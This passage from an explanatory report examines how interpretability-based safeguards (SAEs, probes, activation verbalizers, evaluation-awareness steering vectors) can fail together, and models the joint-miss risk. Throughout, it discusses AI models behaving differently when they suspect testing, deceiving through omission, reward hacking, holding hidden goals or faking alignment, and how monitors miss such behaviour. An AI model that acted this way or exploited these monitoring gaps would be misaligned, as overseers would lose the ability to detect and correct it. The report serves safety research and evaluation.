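| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAE also had features with clear labels, such as words that express kindness. So a clear label and a high score do not show that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

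The "partly random" directions could still learn a lot, so the near-tie is less damning than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction that meets this rule can have a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to a random component of 0.8. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore raise a feature's similarity to the concept it should capture from about 0.02 to about 0.6.

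The versions with fully frozen parts are a stricter comparison, and they did worse than the trained SAE. Their explained variance was 0.58 and 0.60, against 0.85 for the trained SAE, and they scored roughly 0.6 in editing, against a little over 0.7. About 30% of the features had good labels when the patterns that activate them were random. A fully frozen version equaled the trained SAE only in detecting concepts, where both scored 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, since a few out of more than 70,000 will track almost any concept by chance. Training evidently has an effect, but at least one of the standard tests can barely detect it. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

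### Benchmarks that reward the wrong SAE

Researchers improve SAEs by making small changes and keeping whichever version scores best. If the score is unreliable, they may keep a worse version, and everyone who later uses the published SAE inherits the mistake. Chanin audited the measures of overall quality in SAEBench, the suite most researchers use for these comparisons.

He first ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable. For detecting a concept with one feature the answer was 0.035, and for the accuracy of labels it was 0.016. Both of the corresponding gaps in the table above are 0.03. By this standard the gap in detecting concepts could be pure noise, whereas the gap in labelling is probably real, if small. (Chanin used a different SAE, but it was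 of similar size and read the same layer of the same model.)

Two benchmarks measure what happens when researchers switch off the features most associated with a concept. One checks whether this removes a false association from a classifier, such as that all doctors are men. The other checks whether it damages the classifier for that concept while sparing related ones. With 500 features switched off, scores on both fell during training, which is a worse problem than noise because by these measures an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one. On artificial data, the first benchmark's scores also became negatively correlated with true quality when many features were switched off. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark to evaluate SAEs.

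Chanin then trained four versions of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, three times each. SAE developers face this kind of comparison in practice. Only seven of 34 measurements could distinguish the versions with any confidence. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, and Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can reconstruct well while missing over 90% of the features. On several of the other 27, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. When he compared very different SAEs, the benchmarks' rankings were moderately correlated (0.44 on average), but for the four similar versions the correlation was only 0.08.

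The most reliable benchmark Chanin tested uses 113 datasets, while its older version used five. It too had trouble with similar versions, but its greater reliability suggests that testing on far more data would help.

### Shuffled answers

Missing baselines affect more than SAEs. Researchers have long trained predictors to recover a property from a model's internal numbers. When a predictor succeeds, they often conclude that the model represents the property. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning on BERT in *LLMs Explain't*. They used only BERT's numerical representation of each word to predict lists of properties that people associate with it. On one dataset they scored 0.25, and the method could score at most 0.27.

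They then shuffled the properties so that the words no longer had the right ones. The predictor still scored 0.10, compared with 0.01 for completely random values. The original score of 0.25 is well above the shuffled score, so BERT's representations probably do hold some of this knowledge, although Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the two scores as nearly the same. But a researcher who compared 0.25 with zero would overestimate how much. More worryingly, when the researchers replaced only the categories, so that a dog might be listed as a kind of tool, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Someone testing whether BERT understands categories could therefore have got a good score from a dataset in which all the categories were wrong.

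Studies of probes for evaluation awareness need to include, as a control, ordinary prompts that look like tests. Without them, high accuracy doesn't show whether a probe detects the model's suspicion that it is being tested or only the subject matter of the prompts.

### Errors in labels and descriptions

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels and other language models grade them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that this is circular, because there is no true label to compare with and a language model still makes the final judgement. They built a system that helps human experts sort features by what went wrong, and tried it with three experts on 16,384 features.

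Some errors in interpretability findings come from the labels given to features. For example, a feature might be active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". These words are all misspelled, but a language model might well label the feature "correspondence". Other errors come from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which may split one concept arbitrarily between two features, so that each covers only some mathematical terms. Each feature seems fine on its own, and the problem appears only when someone compares them. An auditor who used only one of them to flag transcripts would miss about as many relevant transcripts as she found.

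Kim and colleagues use agreement between several language models as a sign that a label is reliable, but warn that the models may agree because they share biases. They therefore also compare several scoring methods and leave the final judgement to a person.

Activation verbalizers need no labels, but they introduce their own errors. The false claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found probably come in part from the training, which rewards a description for how well a second model can rebuild the activations from it. Suppose the activations show that the user speaks Russian, and the description mentions "a Russian-speaking student from Kazan". If the second model has learned to use "Russian-speaking" and ignore the rest, the invented student and city don't lower the reward. This fits the researchers' advice to trust a description's themes over its details.

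The verbalizer can also omit a thought with little effect on its score. A thought that accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations can raise the score by about 0.01 at most, even if it is the only thought an auditor cares about.

A verbalizer can also add its own knowledge to its descriptions. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested earlier verbalizers on the benchmarks that researchers had used to support them. They found that a system could do well on these benchmarks using only the input text, without access to the model's activations. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge rather than that of the model it was describing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start their verbalizer as a copy of the model under study, so the two should have similar knowledge,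 but the verbalizer could still guess at a motive that fits the text.

Auditors can't easily tell when a verbalizer's description is a guess. If a model deletes a test file, a sensible reader might guess that it was worried about its score, and a verbalizer might produce the same guess whether or not the activations contain that worry. The description would then sound most convincing when it added nothing to what the auditor could already guess from the model's behaviour.

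### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged the assumption of superposition, which he had helped to establish. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that networks mostly do not pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that researchers misread the early evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, with a technical paper still to come.

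The best-known piece of that evidence is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated things. He now thinks it detects a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. A later revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

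Cammarata's reinterpretation of one neuron proves little, but he also retrained InceptionV1. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer. He made ordinary improvements to the architecture, kept the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. If the original model had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, these improvements should not have helped, since the new model had no more neurons.

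Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks will combine more unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Cammarata reports that they instead learned broader concepts. For example, a smaller network has one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has neurons for particular kinds of car. This is his strongest evidence, because his account and superposition predict different results and other researchers can repeat the experiment.

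One proposed explanation for neurons that seem to do several things is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its jobs were unrelated.

Poor tools can also make neurons look messier than they are. One neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs as well, but often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, describes another neuron that responded to words beginning with "pr", to strings of encoded characters and to some Bengali. When decoded, the strings also contained "pr" words. This is the opposite of the BERT illusion, in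 which neurons looked simpler than they were.

His numbers are less firm for language models. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each of these is a pole. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

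A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only 1.7% of neurons, but Mowshowitz notes that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is that the standard for judging whether a neuron is interpretable has changed along with the tools.

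### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. As IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports, he thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, has Chris Potts of Stanford University calling the essay little more than a hunch. (Potts was one of those who replied to Makelov and colleagues.)

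The complaint about definitions is serious. People are good at finding a theme in almost any set of examples, which is how the BERT illusion arose, and the labels that Korznikov and colleagues got for partly random features show that language models are good at it too. The significance of the 90% figure therefore depends on how the same judges would rate random mixtures of neurons. Cammarata would have a strong case if they found one main job in 20% of the mixtures, but a result of 80% would mostly show that the judges were generous. The retrained InceptionV1 is less open to this objection, as long as he judged the old and new versions by the same standard.

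According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding neurons one at a time cannot guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might mean something different when a neuron for socks is also active. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Cammarata considers the importance of combinations an open question.

*Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing what the network does with it, just as knowing what the words in a book mean is a small part of knowing what the book argues.

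### Which tools depend on superposition

If Cammarata is right, SAEs would be undermined the most. Their main purpose is to separate concepts that the network has mixed together, and if neurons already represent separate concepts, researchers could study them directly. Anthropic would have less reason to screen transcripts with SAE features, though it could use neurons instead.

Many SAEs, including those of Korznikov and colleagues, take their input from the residual stream, a list of numbers whose values every layer adds to, rather than from neurons. In GPT-2 XL this list has 1,600 entries, and all 307,200 neurons write to it. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, 307,200 directions would have to share 1,600 dimensions, so most of them would overlap with others. Clear neurons would therefore weaken the case for SAEs, but interpreting the stream itself would still require some way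 to separate those directions.

Probes depend very little on superposition. A probe is trained on labelled examples and needs only a usable difference between the activations for the two labels. The Gemini probes would have the same error rates whether Cammarata is right or wrong.

Steering vectors made from contrasting prompts rely on linear representation, which the essay mostly does not dispute, and they don't rely on superposition either. They could still have a problem if, as Cammarata thinks, broad concepts such as deception are built from many finer parts that matter for safety. A single vector for "deception" would then be an average of these parts, and subtracting it might suppress some and miss others.

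Verbalizers are trained to describe activations as a whole and do not split them into features, so clean neurons would not correct their errors. But clean neurons might give auditors something to check a description against. If a verbalizer reported that a model was thinking about a grader, an auditor could look for active neurons related to grading. That would be a better check than asking another verbalizer, although the verbalizer and the neuron check would still read the same network using methods from the same field.

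### Useful tools with doubtful theories

Defenders of these tools can accept most of this evidence. One reply is that a tool may work even if the theory behind it is false. The Gemini probes are one example. Another is Anthropic's screening of transcripts with SAE features, where a badly labelled feature does no harm if the transcripts it flags do contain misbehaviour.

This reply is good but incomplete, because usefulness also has to be measured, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a mixed record. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary published on Potts's Stanford website, SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts in them. They also did not reliably help the AI auditors of Claude Haiku 3.5.

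It is also easier to check what a tool finds than what it misses. If screening with features flags 50 bad transcripts, people can read them to confirm that they are bad. Nobody reads the millions of transcripts it didn't flag, so a feature that misses nine out of ten bad transcripts looks as good as one that misses none. Counting the misses requires a labelled test set, which for hidden goals means using models in which someone has deliberately planted one.

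Another reply is that better controls expose many illusions, and several cases support this. Bolukbasi and colleagues exposed one just by using a second collection of text, and Abdelhalim and colleagues exposed another just by shuffling their data. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so a team that publishes a new SAE could easily train a partly random one for comparison. In the tiny network above, patching three numbers separately was enough to expose the illusion.

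These controls were easy to run, but they came late. Researchers had scaled SAEs up to leading commercial models by 2024, two years before Korznikov and colleagues published their baselines. Korznikov and colleagues cite several papers from 2025 in which SAEs did poorly on practical tasks, but a developer who looked only at the standard tests could easily have missed the problem. All of these errors can happen by accident, and a model that deliberately evaded inspection would add to them. A control exposes only the kind of mistake it was designed for. For example, shuffling the data would not have revealed a dormant path, and patching numbers one at a time would not have revealed a label that holds for only one collection of text.

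## How one error reaches several safeguards, and where it stops

A badly labelled feature causes trouble for whoever uses it, but it can weaken several safeguards at once only if they share something that spreads the mistake. This could be an assumption every team makes, a tool they reuse, the data they test their tools on, or the list of behaviours they look for.

### Shared assumptions

Two teams can make the same mistake without sharing any code or data. Suppose a model represents deception and test awareness differently after several hours of coding than it does in short conversations. Researchers found the directions for both concepts in short conversations, and everyone assumes these directions keep their meaning in long ones.

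The monitoring team's probe gives a low score to a long session in which the model deceives its user. The auditors collect transcripts with high scores for deception, so they miss this session. The evaluators subtract the test-awareness direction during a long test and see no change, so they conclude that the model's good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests.

Each team gets a reassuring result, and the results agree. Training a new probe on more short examples won't help. Labelled examples of long sessions would expose the problem, just as testing showed that the averaging probe for Gemini missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. But nobody will pay for those labels until someone doubts the assumption.

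### Reused tools

The May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 contains two examples of reuse. Anthropic used the same three vectors both to measure the model's evaluation awareness and to suppress it, as it did with Mythos 5. It also used SAE features in two parts of its audit. It screened training transcripts in the same way as for Mythos Preview, and an AI investigator checked which features were active in transcripts that already looked concerning, to see whether the model's internal state contradicted its stated reasoning.

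Anthropic does not say whether the screening and the investigation used the same SAE. If they did, a missing feature would affect both. For example, if the SAE had no feature for a grader, the screening could not flag a transcript on the basis that the model was thinking about one. If another method flagged that transcript, the investigator still would not find the feature. A live monitor built on this SAE would have the same gap, and an evaluator who used the SAE to count how often the model thinks about graders would get zero.

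A better SAE would fix all of this, so a reused tool is easier to repair than a shared assumption. A different tool can also help where the SAE falls short. Anthropic ran a verbalizer on tens of thousands of Opus 4.8's training episodes, at fifty random tokens in each. In about 5% of the episodes, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. Anthropic does not yet trust this method to give precise rates.

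### Shared validation data

Suppose a developer tests its tools on 1,000 transcripts, and the model is deceptive in 500 of them. In 440, it lies outright. In the other 60, its statements are true but leave out something important, and the labellers marked these 60 as honest.

The monitoring team compares two probes. Probe A catches every open lie but no omissions, which is 440 of the 500 deceptive transcripts, or 88%. Probe B catches all 500 and raises no real false alarms. But the 60 omissions are labeled honest, so probe A scores 440 of 440 with no false alarms. Probe B appears to raise 60 false alarms among the 560 transcripts labeled honest, a rate of about 11%, so the team picks probe A.

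The auditors use the same transcripts to choose a feature for deception, and they also choose one that fails to detect omissions. The evaluators use the same transcripts to choose a language model that grades test results, and they keep one that grades omissions as good behaviour. That grader reads only text, so a safeguard can pick up this error without using activations.

This example is invented, but something similar could happen with the prompts that researchers use to build tools. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used automated pipelines to generate the contrasting prompts for two of its three awareness vectors and the contrasting pairs it used to select SAE features. If one pipeline did both jobs and represented a concept too narrowly, the vectors and the selected features would share that flaw.

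Small validation sets cause a different problem. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates how many harmless cases a developer needs to set an alarm threshold. To be 95% sure that a monitor will wrongly flag at most 5% of harmless cases, the developer must test it on at least 59 independent ones, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With fewer, even a threshold at the highest score in the set could be too low. The minimum for a 10% limit is 29. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 harmless cases, so Gao set no threshold for it. A company that used those 23 cases to set thresholds for several monitors could get all of them wrong because of the same few unusual examples.

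### A shared list of behaviours

Anthropic chose in advance which concepts to screen for in Opus 4.8's training, including deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). If a company uses one such list for all its safeguards, a behaviour that isn't on it gets no probe, feature or test scenario, and can go unnoticed even when every tool works perfectly.

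In one case from Opus 4.8, someone asked the model to describe an image, but there was no image. The model made up a description and never acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing, although a feature labelled "missing attachment" was active. This case would have been hard to plan for, because nobody would put "missing attachment" on a list of dangers. The AI investigator found the feature because it could search all the active features.

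The investigator for Claude Opus 5 also looked for mismatches in general. It repeatedly found the verbalizer using "self-preservation" to describe notes the model left for its own future sessions. Anthropic didn't consider this concerning in itself, partly because the descriptions never included a first-person wish to survive. An open-ended search can find mismatches nobody listed, but only in the transcripts it receives, and the behavioural monitors that select those transcripts rely on some notion of what counts as concerning.

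### The control vectors for Opus 4.8

Anthropic's steering experiment on Opus 4.8 shows how hard it can be to tell what a shared tool does. The company took 200 audit scenarios, favouring those in which the model tended to write that it might be in a test, and subtracted each of the three awareness vectors in turn. The model then wrote less about being tested and behaved somewhat worse, with notable increases in deception, cooperation with misuse and important omissions.

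For comparison, Anthropic subtracted control vectors made from irrelevant pairs of prompts, such as the two about a train that it also used for Mythos 5. The controls also made the model write less about tests and behave worse. Their effects were smaller, except that one control reduced remarks about tests roughly as much as the awareness vectors did.

The claim that steering reveals untested behaviour depends on two inferences. The first is that steering removed the model's awareness of tests, because the model wrote less about them. The second is that this awareness had been improving its behaviour, because the model behaved worse when steered. The exceptional control undermines the first inference, because steering along an irrelevant direction reduced remarks about tests by about as much. Steering may just disturb the model enough that it stops commenting on its situation.

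The other controls weaken the second inference. In an invented example, the average misbehaviour score is 1.0 without steering, 1.3 with a control vector and 1.5 with an awareness vector. If the two vectors disturb the model equally, the disturbance accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 increase, and only 0.2 comes from what the awareness vector represents. If the awareness vector disturbs the model more, what it represents accounts for less than 0.2. Steering in every direction Anthropic tried reduced the quality of the model's output, and one control reduced it so much that Anthropic left that control out of the comparison of output quality.

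Anthropic also read summaries of the scenarios that changed most, and often found that the model's reasoning identified a concern that its final answer did not address. Anthropic tentatively takes this to mean that awareness of tests makes Opus 4.8 a little more honest and thorough. But a model whose output has got worse might also omit a concern it had just raised. Checking how often this happened with the control vectors would help to separate the two explanations.

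Anthropic's interpretation still has some support. The control suppressed remarks about tests as much as the awareness vectors did but did not produce as much misbehaviour, so the awareness vectors evidently did more than suppress the remarks. They may have removed awareness that the model never wrote down. They may also have weakened the model's honesty directly, since one vector came from prompts about agents that behave differently when observed.

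Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that steering reduced that model's stated awareness of being tested but, at least by some measures, had little effect on its unstated awareness. Mowshowitz also discusses the possibility that the model recognises misuse partly by suspecting a test. If so, it might be just as suspicious of a real attacker, and steering would make it look worse than it is in real use. The Opus 4.8 experiment is some evidence that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but poor evidence of how much better.

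The size of the effect matters more for newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether the internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. They did in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

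### A hypothetical monitor and audit built on the same vectors

Anthropic reports using the three vectors only to measure and suppress evaluation awareness. Suppose a company also used them in a live monitor to flag sessions in which the model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, and its auditors used the scores to decide which transcripts to read.

The consequences would depend on what was wrong with the vectors. If they responded only to text about testing, like the mistaken probe in the three-number example, all three safeguards would fail together. The monitor would give a low score to a session in which the model silently suspected that someone was watching, so the auditors would never read it. The evaluators' steering would only appear to work.

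But the vectors might measure awareness correctly and cause unrelated damage when someone subtracts them. In that case, only the steering experiment would give misleading results, and the hypothetical monitor and audit would work as intended. The control results fit both possibilities. Used as probes, the vectors gave higher scores to simulated audits than to real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, but that difference could also come from the text itself.

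### When agreement misleads

Developers naturally trust a result more when a second tool confirms it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal. A tool gives the all-clear to 90% of models without a hidden goal, and wrongly to 20% of models with one. If it gives this model the all-clear, the chance of a hidden goal falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 18%.

A second tool with the same error rates also gives the all-clear. If its errors are independent, the chance falls to

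0.04 / (0.04 + 0.81) = 5%.

If the second tool makes exactly the same errors as the first, it is certain to agree, so the chance is still 18%. A developer who assumed the errors were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost four. The developer could make this mistake even if both tools had excellent test results.

Agreement between tools is stronger evidence when they have less in common. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also stated their suspicion of tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Counting these statements requires no theory of activations, so the count supports the 43% figure better than a second reading of the activations would. The two measures aren't fully independent, because a model that has just written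 about a test will probably have activations related to tests.

### Detection without correction

An error can also affect one use of a signal without affecting its other uses. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied seven small, older models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 trivia questions and trained probes to detect wrong answers from its activations. They then used the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers as a steering vector.

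The probes worked, but not very well. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, each model's best probe scored the wrong answer higher between 58% and 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Roy and colleagues consider the signal reliable only in models with more than about a billion parameters. Steering did not correct a single wrong answer in any of the seven models, at any of the six strengths they tried.

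They suggest that the probe may have found something that accompanies wrong answers without causing them, or that the steering may have been too crude, since it changed one layer at one position. A simpler obstacle is that steering can't supply a fact the model never learned, and the smallest model answered only 13% of the questions correctly. But the exact zero is odd, because each model gave at least about 180 wrong answers, and some of these should have become right by luck if steering had changed many of them without ruining the output.

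Whichever explanation is correct, a probe for a signal may still work even if a steering experiment on that signal failed. Steering requires a signal that affects the model's behaviour, while monitoring only requires one that accompanies the danger.

Roy and colleagues also compared the probes with a simpler detector, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. The simpler detector did better in five of the seven models, but the size of its advantage is unclear because the gap for one model is 0.157 in their abstract and 0.101 in their table. Unlike the simpler detector, the probe can raise a warning before the model has written anything.

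### Misses, false alarms and errors that stay local

A monitor with a useful signal can also fail because of its threshold. Gao tested probes on an AI agent that had just read text containing an attacker's instructions. The agent made ten attempts at each task, and one probe ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones about 92% of the time. But with a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Gao treats the result as provisional because he had wanted at least 40 such cases.

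For example, suppose that out of 100 safe cases, 6 score higher than every unsafe case and the other 94 score lower than every unsafe case. An unsafe case then outranks a safe one 94% of the time. But a monitor allowed only 5 false alarms needs a threshold above the lowest-scoring of those 6, and therefore above every unsafe case, so it catches nothing. An auditor with the same scores could read the 20 highest-ranked cases and find up to 14 unsafe ones.

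False alarms do less damage than misses because people can see them. Suppose a probe meant to detect test awareness responds instead to the topic of testing. It will flag a programmer who asks the model to write tests for her software. Someone who looks into the alarm will find an ordinary request and may realise what the probe detects. A false alarm in one safeguard can therefore expose an error before it causes misses in another. But a team that tires of frequent false alarms may raise the threshold and miss more attacks. The thresholds on two of Gao's monitors were meant to produce 10% false alarms but produced about 19% and 20%.

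Other errors affect only part of a tool. An SAE has thousands of features, and a wrong label on one does not change the others. While screening Opus 4.8's training, Anthropic found transcripts in which the model kept switching between answers. Distress features led Anthropic to these transcripts, so a faulty deception feature wouldn't have hidden them. Of the three awareness vectors, the one for monitoring damaged the model's output far more than the others, so its results are more doubtful than theirs.

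The same is partly true of a company's overall case for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that its models are unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that appears in every context. Only one rests on the alignment assessment. The others rest on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, and how the company trained the current models. An error in measuring evaluation awareness would directly weaken the argument based on the alignment assessment. If the company audited its earlier models with the same tools, the error could also weaken the argument based on experience with those models. A shared foundation makes joint failure more likely but not certain, because the error must make every safeguard miss the same dangerous case.

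## Calculating the chance that all safeguards fail together

How much risk a shared foundation adds depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how badly the safeguards perform if it is. A formula combines these numbers. The values below are invented, because nobody has measured them for real safeguards, but they show how the risk changes with them.

### The joint-miss formula

Suppose a company has n safeguards that all rest on one research foundation, and it assigns probability q to that foundation being sound. This q is a degree of confidence rather than a frequency, because the foundation either is sound or isn't and the company doesn't know which. Each safeguard misses a dangerous case with probability p if the foundation is sound, and with a higher probability r if it is unsound. In either state, the safeguards miss independently of one another.

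All n safeguards then miss a case with probability pⁿ if the foundation is sound and rⁿ if it is unsound. Weighting each result by the probability of its state gives

joint miss = q × pⁿ + (1 − q) × rⁿ.

Take three safeguards with q = 0.9, p = 0.1 and r = 0.8. The overall miss rate of each one is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17.

Someone who assumed that the three fail independently would calculate 0.17³ = 0.0049, or about one dangerous case in 200. The formula gives

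0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.512 = 0.0009 + 0.0512 = 0.0521,

or about one in 19, which is more than ten times as high.

A real developer's estimate could be further off, because 0.17 is an average over two states and the developer is in only one of them. If the foundation is sound, tests will show a miss rate of about 0.1. If it is unsound, a good test would show 0.8, but a test that relies on the same mistaken foundation might still show 0.1. A developer who measures 0.1 would calculate 0.1³ = 0.001, which is too low by a factor of 52.

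The figure of one in 19 is also an average. There is a 90% chance that the foundation is sound and about one dangerous case in 1,000 gets through, and a 10% chance that it is unsound and about half of them do. Over 100 dangerous cases, the probability that at least one gets through is about 19%. If each case had its own separate 5.21% chance, it would be over 99%. So the company will probably see no harm in those 100 cases, but if the foundation is unsound, it should expect about 51 of them to get through.

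### Adding more safeguards

With the same q, p and r, the joint miss probability falls much more slowly than the independent calculation predicts:

| Number of safeguards | If failures were independent | With the shared foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.0049 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.00014 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.00000002 | 0.011 |

If the safeguards fail independently, each new one removes 83% of the remaining risk. If they share a foundation, nearly all the remaining risk soon comes from the possibility that the foundation is unsound. In that state a new safeguard catches only one case in five, so each addition then removes only about 20% of the remaining risk.

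Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything the first one lets through. Correlation between the safeguards' failures reduces this benefit but does not eliminate it.

### Why the correlation looks harmless

Alotaibi and Ahmed also give an exact formula for two safeguards that check the same input. When both have the same miss rate m, it simplifies to

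both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the example, two safeguards both miss with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.073. Solving for the correlation gives

ρ = (0.073 − 0.0289) / (0.17 × 0.83) = 0.31.

Three such safeguards with a correlation of 0.31, which many people would call modest, fail together ten times as often as independence predicts. The mismatch between the size of the correlation and its effect on joint failure grows with confidence in the foundation. If q is 0.99, the correlation is only 0.05, but the joint miss probability is 0.0061, still five times the 0.0012 that independence predicts.

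Each miss is evidence that the foundation is unsound, so it raises the chance that the next safeguard will miss too. Before any safeguard has missed, the chance that the foundation is unsound is 10%. After one safeguard misses a dangerous case, that chance rises to 47%, and the second safeguard has a 43% chance of missing the same case. If the second also misses, the chance that the foundation is unsound rises to 88%, and the third has a 71% chance of missing the case.

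Testing the safeguards on many cases would not reveal the correlation of 0.31, which comes entirely from not knowing which state holds. Within either state the safeguards miss independently, so a team that compared their misses would find a correlation near zero.

### Where the risk lies

The unsound state accounts for 0.0512 of the 0.0521 joint miss probability, or 98%. Making the safeguards better at what they already do therefore barely helps. If better training data and thresholds cut p from 0.1 to 0.05, the joint miss probability falls only to 0.0513, and even if p were zero, it would still be 0.0512.

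The work would still look very successful, because a developer who assumed the foundation was sound would calculate that the chance that all three safeguards fail together had fallen from 0.1³ to 0.05³, an eightfold improvement.

To see how much confidence would change this, set the two parts of the formula equal. They contribute the same amount when

(1 − q) / q = (p / r)ⁿ = (1/8)³ = 1/512.

So unless the developer is at least 99.8% confident that the foundation is sound, most of the risk comes from the possibility that it isn't. The safeguards' joint protection depends more on the foundation as the developer adds more of them. With ten safeguards, the odds in favor of the foundation being sound would have to be about a billion to one before most of the risk came from elsewhere.

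Even 99.8% would be hard to justify for interpretability, because many illusions passed the field's usual checks before somebody added the missing control. A defensible value for q would have to come from tests whose answers people know by other means. With such a value, researchers could also use the formula to compare ways of spending a research budget.

### Assumptions that could change the result

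The formula assumes that the safeguards miss independently within each state, which is optimistic because some dangerous cases are harder to spot than others, whatever the method. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that differences in difficulty alone are enough to make independently written programs fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise found that difficulty explained much of the association between the safeguards they tested.

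In the sound state, differences in case difficulty have little effect on the overall result. Suppose half the cases are hard, and each safeguard misses 20% of those and none of the rest. The average p is still 0.1, but all three safeguards now miss together with probability 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.004 instead of 0.001. This raises the overall joint miss probability only from 0.0521 to 0.0548.

Difficulty matters more in the unsound state. For example, a shared mistake about long conversations would tend to make all three safeguards fail on the same long sessions. If they miss exactly the same 80% of cases, the joint miss probability in that state rises from 0.512 to 0.8, and the overall probability rises to 0.0809.

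Another simplification is that a foundation is either sound or unsound, when real errors vary in severity. Suppose an unsound foundation is equally likely to cause a miss rate of 0.6 or of 1. The average is still 0.8, and each safeguard's overall miss rate is still 0.17, but the joint miss probability rises to

0.0009 + 0.05 × 0.6³ + 0.05 × 1³ = 0.0617.

The worst errors count disproportionately because the formula raises r to the third power.

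Using the same r for every safeguard may be too pessimistic for those that depend less on interpretability theory, such as the Gemini probes. Giving each safeguard its own p and r solves this. The product of the individual p values then replaces pⁿ, and the product of the individual r values replaces rⁿ.

The shared condition can also be something other than an error in interpretability. Dung and Mai consider the possibility that a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. They think this could defeat five of the seven alignment techniques they compare, including training on human feedback and editing a model's representations. In this case, q in the formula would be the probability that the model has not learned to pretend.

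### The beta-factor model

Engineers have calculated joint failures of hardware for decades. Their standard tool, the beta-factor model, dates from 1974 and comes from the nuclear industry. It splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

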